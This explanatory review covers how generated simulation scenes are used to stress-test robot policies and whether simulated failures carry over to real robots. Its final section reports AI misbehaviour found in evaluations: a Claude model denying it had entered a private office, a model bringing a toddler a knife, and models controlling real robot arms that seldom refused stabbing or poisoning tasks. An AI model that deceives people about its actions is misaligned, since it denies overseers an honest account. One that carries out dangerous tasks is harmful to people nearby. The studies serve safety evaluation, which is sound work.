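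In *SimWorld Studio* (2026), a coding agent builds 3D worlds, and a second agent learns to navigate them. The worlds have eight levels of difficulty, defined by path length and obstacle density. Only the learner's average success rate on a batch determines whether the level changes. If the rate passes a threshold, the next batch is harder, and otherwise the level stays the same. On a separate benchmark, a learner trained this way succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 72% for one trained at a fixed level and 50% for one with no training.

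A success rate shows how hard a batch was but not why the learner failed. A few lines of code could also have chosen which of the eight levels to use next. The experiment is therefore good evidence for adapting the difficulty, though only weakly suggests that a language model is needed to do it.

### How CoDA names a cause

Yu, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CoDA*, try to use the reason for each failure as well as the failure rate. Their generator, GPT-5.5, writes scene programs with three parts, and it can change any one of them while keeping the other two fixed:

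- The task covers the instruction, the success predicate, and the state of the objects at the start and end.
- The layout covers where objects are, what they rest on or in, how much space surrounds them and what hides them from view.
- The object attributes cover shape, size, mass, friction, joints and appearance.

A round of testing and training works like this:

1. GPT-5.5 writes new scenes. The simulator rejects any in which objects overlap, fall over or have an implausible size.
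2. The policy attempts each remaining scene 16 times.
3. A critic, which is GPT-5.5 again with video as input, examines a sample of the failures. It also receives the contacts between objects, the robot's joint states and the output of the success predicate at every step.
4. For each failure, the critic blames the task, the layout, the attributes or the policy's own movements. It also names the phase in which things went wrong, such as the approach or the grasp, and gives a cause in words with the evidence for it.
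5. The program groups similar diagnoses. One example is an object that stands next to the target, on the side from which the arm approaches, and hides it.
6. New scenes test each diagnosis that blames part of the scene. If a diagnosis passes, CoDA stores a program that can recreate the difficulty in later rounds.

The success predicate determines whether a rollout succeeded, so a mistaken critic can waste scenes but can't cause a success to be recorded as a failure. However, the model that acts as the critic also wrote the predicate, so a misinterpretation of the task could affect both.

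CoDA favours difficulties where the policy still fails but training has recently helped. It reserves 15% of its scenes for new situations and 10% for revisiting old difficulties, which should limit how much the range of scenes narrows.

### One diagnosis and its control scenes

In a hypothetical run of the bowl task, the policy fails to pick up a bowl that has a cereal box beside it. The critic attributes the failure to the layout, because the box hides the bowl as the arm approaches. But the bowl was also unusually wide, so its size might be the real cause.

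The generator starts from a scene in which the box is well away from an ordinary bowl, and writes two batches of eight scenes. Scenes in the targeted batch put the box at different points beside the bowl and change nothing else. Scenes in the control batch keep the original layout and change the bowl's size, mass and colour. Each scene is run 16 times, for 128 rollouts per batch. The table shows two possible results.

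| Successes in targeted scenes | Successes in control scenes | Verdict on "the box is to blame" |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 128 (35%) | 90 of 128 (70%) | Accepted |
| 83 of 128 (65%) | 58 of 128 (45%) | Rejected |

CoDA accepts a diagnosis when the policy succeeds less often in the targeted scenes than in the control scenes. This improves on asking a model to explain a video, because it tests the explanation on scenes the critic hasn't seen.

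The starting scene matters a lot. If the box had already been beside the bowl, every control scene would have kept it there and been hard too, so the test might have rejected a correct diagnosis.

The rule also sets no minimum gap between the two batches. If the box and the bowl's size mattered equally, the targeted batch would score lower about half the time by chance, and the diagnosis would pass. As in LIBERO-Plus, the result also depends on how much each factor changes.

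A control that changes a different factor can't confirm exactly how the cause works either. In the first row of the table, the box may have hurt performance by hiding the bowl, or the policy may do badly whenever anything is close to its target. Putting the box equally close on the far side of the bowl, where it hides nothing, would help distinguish these explanations.

### How often the critic was wrong

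The control scenes refuted 18.2% of the critic's diagnoses, which would otherwise have shaped later scenes. The true share of wrong diagnoses is probably higher, because some pass this check by luck. If wrong diagnoses pass half the time and right ones always pass, about 36% were wrong.

Yu and colleagues also compared the diagnoses with those of two human annotators, using a sample of 100. Agreement was 73.6% without the control scenes and 82.4% with them. With a sample this small, the difference could be due to chance.

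A comparison of four critics gives better evidence that the test works.

| Critic | Diagnoses refuted | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18.2% | 82.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.3% | 81.5% |
| InternVL3-78B | 24.1% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 27.5% | 73.8% |

The control scenes refuted more of the diagnoses from critics that agreed less with people. Human annotation and simulation ranked the four models in the same order, which is encouraging because they are very different ways to check a diagnosis.

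Some of the accepted diagnoses also carried over to other kinds of task. The stored programs refer to roles, such as target and obstacle, so a difficulty found in a pick-and-place task can be rebuilt in a stacking task. About 48% of all transferred scenes had a useful level of difficulty, compared with 29% of scenes from programs learned from scratch with the same amount of language-model use.

### Better aimed, slightly narrower

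Yu and colleagues consider a scene usefully difficult if the policy solves it between 20% and 80% of the time, or in four to 12 of 16 rollouts. The table compares CoDA with uniform variants, which don't depend on how the policy performed.

| Measure | Uniform variants | CoDA without control scenes | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes that pass the physical checks | 71.3% | 88.2% | 88.9% |
| Scenes of useful difficulty | 24.6% | 58.4% | 66.7% |
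| Coverage (entropy) | 3.42 bits | 3.21 bits | 3.18 bits |

CoDA also keeps a record of scenes that failed the physical checks and how it repaired them, so the generator can avoid repeating its own mistakes. This record, rather than the policy's failures, probably explains most of the rise in valid scenes. A scene that passes the physical checks may still be impossible for the robot.

The second row is the best evidence that feedback can steer a language model. CoDA produced useful scenes 2.7 times as often as uniform variation did, and most of that gain was present before the control scenes were added. But CoDA also drops stored programs whose scenes become too easy or too hard. The table has no row for a generator that receives only success rates, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from information about why the policy failed.

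Steering towards the 20–80% range may well have made the scenes easier. Before CoDA's training began, π0.5 succeeded in only 5.3% of the held-out test scenes, so most uniform variants were probably too hard for it. As in *Eurekaverse*, the feedback matched the difficulty to the policy, and with a stronger policy the same rule would lead to harder scenes.

Coverage fell only slightly. Entropy of 3.42 bits corresponds to about 10.7 equally common kinds of scene, and 3.18 bits to about 9.1, a loss of 15%. This gives less reason to worry that a generator given feedback from failures will keep producing the same few situations. However, the entropy measures variety in the scenes' tasks, layouts and attributes, not in the failures they caused, so a suite could spread evenly over all three and still expose only a handful of weaknesses.

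After training on CoDA's scenes, π0.5 succeeded in 27.6% of the held-out scenes, compared with 18.1% when success rates alone guided the generator. When the system used the critic's diagnoses but had no memory of earlier rounds, π0.5 succeeded in only 19.2%, so the diagnoses helped mainly when the system could reuse what it had learned.

Like Q-DEG, CoDA leaves out scenes that the policy always fails. Its scripted planner already attempts every valid scene, so a tester could keep those that the planner solves but the policy always fails. Yu and colleagues tested the whole system only in simulation, and a diagnosis that holds there could still depend on a quirk in how the simulator models contacts or cameras.

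### Weaknesses written as Python functions

A language model can also propose explanations freely, and statistics can then be used to discard the bad ones. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried this in *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* with agents that search a simulated house for an object such as a bowl or an alarm clock. Their system, WEDGE, records a fixed list of measurements for each attempt, such as the number of doors on the route. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives these measurements for 15 successes and 15 failures, then writes five Python functions that each combine them into one number that might predict failure.

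One of the functions it wrote computes how much of the route the agent has to walk without seeing its target:

blind-path ratio = distance before the target comes into view ÷ length of the shortest route

If the shortest route to a mug is 12 m long and the mug comes into view after 9 m, the ratio is 0.75. WEDGE runs each function on the full set of recorded attempts and discards it if it fails any of four tests:

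1. **Coverage.** The function must give a value for at least 95% of the attempts, and the values must vary.
2. **Redundancy.** Its rank correlation with every measure already kept must be below 0.85.
3. **Prediction.** Success rates in the lowest and highest thirds of its values must differ by at least 10 percentage points, with p below 0.05. The difference must also point the same way, and reach at least five points, in a 30% share of the attempts held back for this check.
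4. **Added value.** It must improve a simple statistical model's ability to tell successes from failures, beyond what the measures already kept can do.

The measures that passed differed between agents. For DD-PPO, a policy trained in the same type of simulated house, the best predictor was how many spots in the target's room had a view of the target. Success rates differed by 28.5 percentage points between the two ends of that scale. For Uni-NaVid, trained in a different set of homes, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best predictor was the blind-path ratio, with gaps of 37.3 and 37.6 points respectively. Gaps this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, even though the system keeps trying new functions until some pass.

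The weaknesses can also change. After Gemini received an example from scenes with long blind paths, its biggest weakness became targets in small rooms of large houses, so a test suite built around the first diagnosis would have been out of date after one round.

WEDGE's four tests check whether a measure predicts failure, which is a weaker standard than CoDA's. Routes with long blind stretches also tend to pass through more rooms, and Uni-NaVid's success rate differed by 34.8 points between routes with few and many room changes. The failures could be caused by the blind stretches, the room changes, or both. Scenes with a long blind path inside a single room would serve as controls, like CoDA's, and help separate the two causes.

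WEDGE also has the same limit as a fixed list, because Gemini can only combine the measurements it receives. For a robot arm, someone would first have to choose to measure things like the space around the bowl or how much of the bowl the camera can see.

### Distinct failures from the same number of rollouts

There seems to be no published comparison of how many distinct failures a language model and random or numerical search each find in robot policies for the same number of rollouts. A tester choosing between these methods would want that comparison.

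Counting only distinct failures can change which testing tool looks better. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) compares several tools on small control problems. In an aircraft collision-avoidance problem, the fuzzing tool MDPFuzz found an average of 183 anomalies, but only nine were distinct. The paper's own method, which spreads its samples evenly over the range of each setting, found about 54, and nearly all were distinct. When GPT-4o chose the settings instead, it exposed about 4,890 anomalies in the same problem. That figure doesn't separate distinct anomalies from repeats, so it doesn't show which method a tester should prefer.

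In WEDGE, a search guided by the diagnosed weakness needed 21,000 rollouts to collect a given number of hard target placements, while a search that ignored the weakness needed about 42,000 to collect the same number. Halving the number of rollouts is useful, but all of these placements target a single weakness.

The closest study to this question is on driving. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) had one language model write traffic scenes in batches of ten. A second, stronger model gave it new advice whenever collisions stopped becoming more frequent or faster. The study compared this method with ChatScene, which gets no feedback, and with PAFOT, a genetic algorithm that varies the same grid of car positions.

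| Measure | Teach-to-Crash | PAFOT | ChatScene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes that ended in a collision | 90.8% | 79.1% | 64.0% |
| Average time to collision | 18.3 s | 23.7 s | 30.3 s |
| Collisions per simulated hour | 136 | 179 | Less than a third of Teach-to-Crash's rate |

The language models do better when the budget is a number of scenes, but the genetic algorithm, PAFOT, does better when it is simulated time, although its hourly rate varied much more between runs. A comparison at equal budget therefore has to specify whether the budget is measured in scenes or simulated time.

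Ghazal and colleagues count distinct failures by grouping them into clusters, and report an average of 404 clusters per run. But a run had at most 450 scenes, and about 91% ended in a collision, so there were at most about 409 collisions. Nearly every collision must have been its own cluster, so the definition of "distinct" was too fine to show how many different weaknesses the cars had. According to a rough test, the car also couldn't have avoided about 40% of the collisions. PAFOT doesn't try to find varied failures, and the study included no search method that does.

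*VLAMotor* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests robot-arm policies without using a language model to generate scenes. Its method takes random scenes from VLATest, ranks them by their distance from the policy's training data in the network's internal representations, and removes near-duplicates. Of the scenes it selected, 92% caused a failure, and they covered 18.9% more kinds of failure than VLATest's own scenes. A language-model generator would have to beat both random sampling and this kind of selection, since selection needs no new ideas about what to put in a scene.

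Two papers give some reason to expect language models to do worse than other optimisers when the task is only to choose numbers. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) found that language models explored less of the search space than the other optimisers tested, and did worse than CMA-ES on physical problems where good solutions are isolated. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) also found that language models did worse than established evolutionary algorithms on continuous problems and sometimes stopped making progress. Neither paper tested robot scenes or let the model add an object, and a fair comparison would need to do both.

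Work on other kinds of agent suggests a design for the missing experiment. *ProbeAgent* (2026), on software agents, aims to find as many distinct types of failure as possible within a budget that covers building, validating and running the tests. Every test comes with a reference solution, so an impossible task can't count as a failure. *DreamTest* (2026) gives several numerical search methods the same number of simulator runs, groups the recorded behaviour into clusters and counts how many clusters each method reaches.

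A version for robot arms could give 3,200 rollouts each to uniform sampling, Q-DEG, a language model with feedback, and a language model without it, all on the same policy. A planner or a person steering the arm would confirm that the failed tasks were possible. People who didn't know which method had produced each failure would then sort the failures by cause. Rollouts on control scenes would have to count towards the 3,200. In CoDA, one round for one family of tasks takes 2,048 rollouts, with 16 on each of 64 targeted scenes and 64 control scenes, so 3,200 would cover about a round and a half.

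## Do the failures found in generated scenes matter on real robots?

Most of the failures that these generators find happen in a simulator. For a simulated failure to matter outside it, the scene has to be one that could occur, the real robot has to fail there too, and the failure has to do some harm. The three multiply:

expected harm = how often the scene occurs × chance that the real robot fails in it × harm per failure

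Suppose a generated scene has a tea towel draped over half of a bowl of hot soup, and the policy knocks the bowl over in simulation. If a household robot does 20 tasks a day, meets this scene once in 1,000 tasks and knocks the bowl over half the time, it will spill soup about once every 100 days. If the real robot can handle the towel, it will spill none, even if the simulated robot often does. A failure rate from a generated suite is at best an estimate of how often the policy fails when it meets such a scene. Few studies measure how often robots meet these scenes in use or whether the simulated failures also happen on real robots.

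### Ordinary, unusual and absurd bowls

A generator that stays close to everyday scenes will mostly find failures that people could have predicted, but one that departs too far from them will find failures that never happen in practice. The table shows three versions of the task of putting a bowl on a plate.

| Version | Scene | Could it occur in a kitchen? | What a failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
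| Ordinary | The bowl starts 6 cm further left | Every day | A weakness that matters, though a fixed list would find it too |
| Unusual but possible | A tea towel covers half of the bowl | Now and then | A weakness that few people would think to test |
| Absurd | The bowl floats 10 cm above the table | Never | Perhaps how the policy works, but not how it will do in a kitchen |

Absurd tests can be useful, as when Zhou and colleagues' nonsense instructions helped show that a policy had memorised its movements. But failures on such tests should not count towards an estimate of how a robot will perform at work.

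Scenes like the one with the towel are the main reason to use a language model, but they are also the easiest to filter out by mistake. A filter that rejects anything odd removes the towel scene along with the floating bowl. A gravity check removes the floating bowl and keeps the towel scene, but it also keeps a table with forty identical bowls, which is stable but almost as unlikely as the floating bowl.

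People are also poor judges of what counts as odd. Mirrors are ordinary household objects, but they aren't among the seven factors in LIBERO-Plus. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added mirrors to the scenes of a simulated benchmark without changing the tasks or success criteria. Many policies did worse, often because they confused reflections with real objects.

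It may be better to judge whether scenes are plausible after the rollouts than before. If a policy fails in 34 of 200 scenes, a person needs to review only those 34 and decide which could happen. This wastes a little simulator time on absurd scenes, but filtering first leaves no record of whether the policy would have failed in the discarded scenes.

### From a video to a digital twin

Another approach is to start from a real scene, which we know can occur. A camera also records ordinary details that people seldom write down. The tester then only has to decide how much to change the scene.

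Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, automate this. Their system turns one video into a digital twin, a simulated copy of the scene, in six steps:

1. It takes the first frame of the video and estimates how far each pixel is from the camera.
2. A vision-language model lists the objects. Another model cuts out one object, fills in the picture behind it, and repeats this until the table is empty, which helps with objects that partly hide one another.
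3. A third model turns each cut-out picture into a 3D shape.
4. The system moves each shape until it lines up with the estimated distances.
5. A vision-language model guesses each object's mass and friction. For drawers and doors, it also writes code for the joints, and a critic model watches the joints move and asks for corrections.
6. The physics simulator pushes overlapping objects apart and lets everything settle.

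This takes about five minutes per object. In uncluttered scenes, the objects ended up an average of 6 mm from their true positions, but when they heavily blocked one another from view, the error was 18 mm, enough to make some grasps fail. Three minutes of manual adjustment per object cut these errors to 4 mm and 7 mm, respectively. Ranawaka and colleagues made such adjustments to the scenes in their robot experiments, so those results didn't come from a fully automatic process.

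A twin's accuracy is limited by what the camera can see. A full bowl and an empty one can look the same from the side, so the guess about mass may be far off. The method also assumes that everything rests on one flat surface, which rules out most shelves. The collection of videos can have gaps too. If researchers film their own laboratories, the tables will be tidy and the collection will lack messier scenes.

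#### Cousins of the original scene

A twin can only repeat one kitchen on one day. To get new tests, SimFoundry makes digital cousins, altered versions that keep what the objects can be used for. It can change three things:

- **Objects.** A model lists an object's parts, such as a mug's handle and body, and suggests changes to their shape, structure or appearance. An image model edits the picture, and the system builds a new 3D shape from it.
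- **Layout.** The program picks a relation from a short list, such as left of, behind or on top of, and moves objects to fit. It can also add extra objects from a library.
- **Tasks.** A model looks at the scene and proposes other things the robot could do there, each with a goal that the simulator can check. From one cluttered table it proposed 13 tasks, including putting a toy burger in a bowl.

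SimFoundry filters new objects for realism by prompting the model to "reject unusual, implausible, or scene-inconsistent objects", with a green banana as an example of a good variation and a red one as a bad one. But some shops do sell red bananas. This caution does little harm in training, which is the main purpose of SimFoundry's cousins. In a stress test, the same filter would exclude a real fruit that might well confuse a robot.

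### Seven tasks in simulation and on real robots

Ranawaka and colleagues compared how often five policies succeeded in the simulated twins and on the real arm. The policies were π0, π0.5, GR00T N1.6, GR00T N1.7 and DreamZero, which is a world-action model rather than a VLA. All five attempted four fairly easy tasks without extra training. For three harder tasks, the researchers first trained π0, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6 further on 50 real demonstrations per task. Each policy made 25 attempts per task.

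Their first measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation. If x is a policy's real success rate, y its simulated one, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all policies, then:

r = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √(Σ (x − x̄)² × Σ (y − ȳ)²)

The correlation r equals 1 when the points lie on any rising straight line, even if it isn't the line where the two rates are equal. For example, r is still 1 if every policy succeeds exactly half as often in simulation as on the real robot.

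The other measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), is based on how simulation ranks the policies. For each policy, the tester finds all the others that simulation puts in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest real-world performance gap between it and any of them. MMRV is the average of these gaps over all the policies. It therefore penalizes swapping a good policy with a bad one much more than swapping two that are nearly equal in reality.

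In the task of throwing away a cup, for example, the real success rates were 48% for π0.5, 20% for π0 and 0% for GR00T N1.6, while the simulated rates were 4%, 0% and 0%. π0 and GR00T N1.6 tied in simulation, although π0 did 20 percentage points better in reality. The formula counts that gap only for the weaker policy, then averages over the three policies, so the MMRV is 0.20 ÷ 3, or 0.067.

The table shows the results for each task, with success rates averaged over the policies.

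| Task | Policies | Real success | Simulated success | Correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a marker in a cup | 5 | 67% | 65% | 0.995 | 0.008 |
| Put a cup in a bowl | 5 | 90% | 74% | 0.907 | 0.016 |
| Put two fruits on a plate | 5 | 25% | 30% | 0.960 | 0.016 |
| Put five objects in a box | 5 | 13% | 21% | 0.810 | 0.016 |
| Stack a bowl and a cup on a plate | 3 | 80% | 33% | 0.883 | 0 |
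| Store a marker in a drawer | 3 | 47% | 8% | 0.915 | 0 |
| Throw a cup in a bin with a lid | 3 | 23% | 1% | 0.910 | 0.067 |

The correlation averages 0.911 over the seven tasks and the MMRV averages 0.018, which are both very good. The four easier tasks support these results well, with the policies succeeding 49% of the time on the real robot and 47% in simulation.

The three harder tasks are weaker evidence. With only three policies, even unrelated scores would give a correlation of 0.9 or more about one time in seven. Success rates on these tasks were also much lower in simulation, averaging 14% against 50% in reality. In the stacking task, π0 never failed on the real robot but failed 66% of the time in simulation. That task still has a perfect MMRV of zero because simulation ranked the policies in an acceptable order.

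This is good enough for choosing between policies. RoboLab's agreement with real robots likewise concerns how four policies rank. A stress test needs more than a correct ranking, because its results are individual failures. On the three harder tasks, about two in five simulated failures would have no real counterpart, even if every real failure had a simulated one.

Ranawaka and colleagues found that agreement between simulation and the real robot on these three tasks rose from 0.902 to 0.951 when they started the simulated robot partway through, for example with the drawer already open. But they compared this shorter simulated task with the whole task on the real robot. Some of the improvement may come from making the simulated task easier, which offsets part of the simulation's extra difficulty.

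Ranawaka and colleagues also ran the same policies in PolaRiS, an earlier system that builds simulations from real scenes, and got a correlation about 0.6 lower. They skipped the brief training on simulated images that PolaRiS's developers recommend giving each policy first, because they wanted to test the policies as they were. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well PolaRiS works when used as recommended.

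#### The same policy trained on real and simulated data

One of SimFoundry's training experiments suggests why policies can do so poorly in simulation. Ranawaka and colleagues trained π0.5 to store the marker in the drawer, using real demonstrations, simulated ones, or both.

| Training demonstrations | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 20% | 60% |
| Simulated | 60% | 20% |
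| Both | 60% | 92% |

Each policy did best in the environment it was trained in. So when a policy trained only on real data fails in a simulator, the cause may be the simulator's slightly inaccurate images and contact physics rather than the tester's change to the scene. The second row shows that a policy trained in simulation can also pass the simulated test and then fail four times out of five on a real table. A search for simulated failures would miss most of those real ones.

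A tester can partly allow for this by also running the policy in the unaltered twin. If the policy succeeds 90% of the time in the twin and 30% with the towel, the towel probably caused the drop. If it succeeds only 20% of the time in the twin, its success rate can fall by at most 20 percentage points, so the towel's effect is hard to measure.

### Would the same failure happen again?

A policy can have the same success rate in simulation and on a real robot but fail in different situations. Suppose a tester tries the same 25 starting positions for a bowl in both. The policy fails at five positions on the left of the table in simulation and at five on the right in reality. The success rate is 80% both times, even though none of the failures found in simulation occurs on the real robot.

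Matching the positions one by one would reveal this. The tester could then work out:

recurrence = positions that fail in both ÷ positions that fail in simulation

The share of simulated failures that recur on the real robot has to be compared with how often that robot fails overall. If it fails at 20% of all positions, about one simulated failure in five will recur by chance, so a recurrence rate of 20% would mean that the simulator predicted where the robot fails no better than chance.

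The SimFoundry study can't supply this figure, because Ranawaka and colleagues matched the range of starting positions but not the individual positions. They did this to compare two distributions and to avoid conclusions that depend on a few exact arm poses. This is a sensible way to compare policies, but it doesn't show whether any particular failure would recur.

A few studies have checked individual failures on hardware. Real arms also did badly with Goel and colleagues' bent plugs and with one of Srikanth and colleagues' reworded instructions. Both results are encouraging, but a few chosen examples can't show what share of a suite's failures would recur on real robots.

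A larger check would be feasible. A tester could pick 20 scenes in which the policy failed in simulation and 20 in which it succeeded, rebuild all 40 on a real table, and run the policy five times in each. The total would be 200 real attempts, less than a quarter of the 885 that Gao and colleagues ran for their taxonomy. The person resetting the table shouldn't know which scenes the policy failed in simulation.

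*Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026) describes RoboColosseum, a project with the AI company Hugging Face that plans to offer 10,000 hours of testing on more than 100 real robots and to publish every rollout, including the failures. If the records include where each object started, other researchers could recreate the failed trials' scenes in a simulator and check whether the policy fails there too.

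#### Failures that the simulator can't produce

Some real failures never appear in simulation because the simulation leaves out their causes. *RoboSimStudio* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In this toolkit, a coding agent builds a simulation of a task from a phone video, then adjusts the physics settings until the simulated motion matches the video. A person can also change the same settings, such as the stiffness of a towel, with sliders.

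In a pilot experiment, one robot arm held a bar while the other wiped a line of marker off it with a sponge. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each built a working simulation in about an hour. Over 14 revisions, the agents' wiping program went from cleaning none of the line to cleaning all of it, and it then worked on the real robot. But in one real attempt, the wiping pushed the bar's support out of place and the sponge lost contact. The support couldn't move in the simulation, so simulated tests could not have found this failure.

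The researchers had varied the sponge's stiffness and generated 30 layouts, but neither helped because the mistake was in something they had treated as fixed. An agent can add a movable support after seeing the failure, but it would be more useful for a language model to look at a finished simulation and list everything the code fixes in place that could move on a real table.

### Edited photographs and generated video

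If simulated pictures and physics are the problem, a tester can try to do without a simulator. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, edit real photographs and predict from them how often a policy would fail, without moving the robot at all. Their method, RoboART, works like this:

1. It takes photographs from the robot's cameras at the start of ordinary attempts.
2. An image model edits each photograph to follow a written request, such as adding a person close to the table. It makes four versions, and a vision-language model picks the best or rejects them all.
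3. The policy processes the edited photograph, and the program compares the numbers inside its network with those for familiar photographs.
4. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the program flags the photograph as an anomaly. It sets the threshold so that the share of ordinary photographs flagged equals the policy's ordinary failure rate.

The prediction is then:

predicted success rate = 1 − share of edited photographs flagged

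If a change to the scene makes the program flag 90 of 100 photographs, the program predicts that the robot will succeed 10% of the time. An image model can also show a towel draped over a bowl on request, which many robot simulators can't do.

Majumdar and colleagues checked RoboART's predictions with more than 500 attempts on a real arm. They chose twelve changes: three colours of light, three colours of table, four extra objects, a person standing nearby, and a different table height. They tested two policies under each change, both of which grasped objects about 65% of the time in ordinary conditions. For one of these policies, changing the table height by a few centimetres cut success to about 10%, while the person made almost no difference. RoboART had correctly predicted that the table height would reduce success more than the person would.

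The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for that policy and 19 for the other. Majumdar and colleagues say that noise would produce errors of roughly this size, since each real rate comes from only about 20 attempts. That seems right for the first policy but generous for the second, because chance alone would produce an average error of at most about nine points. The predicted order of the twelve changes had a rank correlation of 0.8 with the real order for the first policy and 0.7 for the second.

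They then recorded about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions that RoboART had rated worst and retrained the first policy. On the real arm, its success rose to between two and seven times its previous level in those conditions, and to between two and five times under other colours of light and table, for which they had recorded no new demonstrations. So the predicted weaknesses were real, but varied data from any conditions might have helped. Retraining a second copy of the policy on conditions that RoboART had rated as safe would have settled whether the choice of conditions mattered.

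RoboART edits each camera's image separately, so an added object can have one shape in the overhead view and another in the wrist view. Changing the lighting doesn't move the shadows. RoboART also can't test the effect of a heavier bowl, because the bowl would look the same. And because the program uses only the first moment of an attempt, it can predict that a policy will fail but not how.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team adapted Veo, a video-generation model, to take robot actions as input. The policy receives an image and chooses its actions, Veo generates what the cameras would show next, and the policy responds to that. This lets the policy attempt a whole task, as in a physics simulator, without anyone having to build 3D shapes or set friction. An image model can first add new objects or backgrounds to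 the opening image.

The team compared the results from the generated videos with more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight versions of the policy and five tasks on a two-armed robot. The video results predicted which versions would perform better, in both ordinary and altered scenes, and which kinds of change would reduce performance most.

This is again agreement about averages and order. A single failure is also harder to trace in a generated video than in a physics simulator. Veo generates frames that look like a plausible continuation, without calculating contact forces, so a bowl that slips from the gripper may have slipped because the grasp was poor or because Veo generated it that way. In a physics simulator, a tester can at least look up the forces on the bowl's rim.

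### When a failure does harm

A success predicate is a poor measure of harm. It counts a robot that puts the bowl in the wrong place as a failure, though this hurts nobody, and it counts a robot that spills hot soup on the way to the plate as a success. In the photograph experiments, a person close to the table barely affected the success rate, which doesn't measure how close the arm came to the person.

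To look for harm, a tester needs a separate check that can detect it even when the robot completes the task, such as whether anything fell off the table or whether the arm touched a person and how hard. The generator should also place hazards where they are likely to matter. A lit candle in the far corner will rarely cause trouble, so it should go where the arm usually passes, with a safe way to do the task still available. Without a safe way, the scene is a flawed test for the same reason as one with a plate beyond the arm's reach, because no policy could pass it.

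*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested for harm more directly. It gave the five latest generally available Claude models six everyday scenarios, first as written questions and then as live situations in which they controlled a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in their written answers, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

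In another failure, which occurred in 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. A predicate based only on object positions would not catch this, because the harm lies in what the model told people afterwards.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the experiments to bring out failures and warn that the rates don't reflect real-world rates. The 30% figure comes from 100 simulations, so it is fairly precise for that one scenario. But it doesn't account for how often a robot is in a room with both a toddler and a knife, or whether a real robot's cameras would make the mistake more or less likely. The gap between what a model writes and how it acts does carry over to real robots, so a model's good answers about a dangerous situation are weak evidence of what it will do when it has to recognise the situation for itself.

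There is also some evidence of harmful behaviour on real hardware. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on RoboHarm, a benchmark in which GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the robot policy MolmoAct2 controlled real two-armed robots. Researchers repeatedly asked the models to do five dangerous tasks. In 300 trials, the models explicitly refused 22 times, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task.

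RoboHarm shows that the behaviour can occur on a real robot, but its instructions were themselves dangerous. Generated scenes are more useful for finding harm that nobody asked for, such as a robot reaching past a candle to get a bowl. The examples with the knife and the toddler are closer to this kind of harm, but nobody has yet repeated them with a real arm and a doll.
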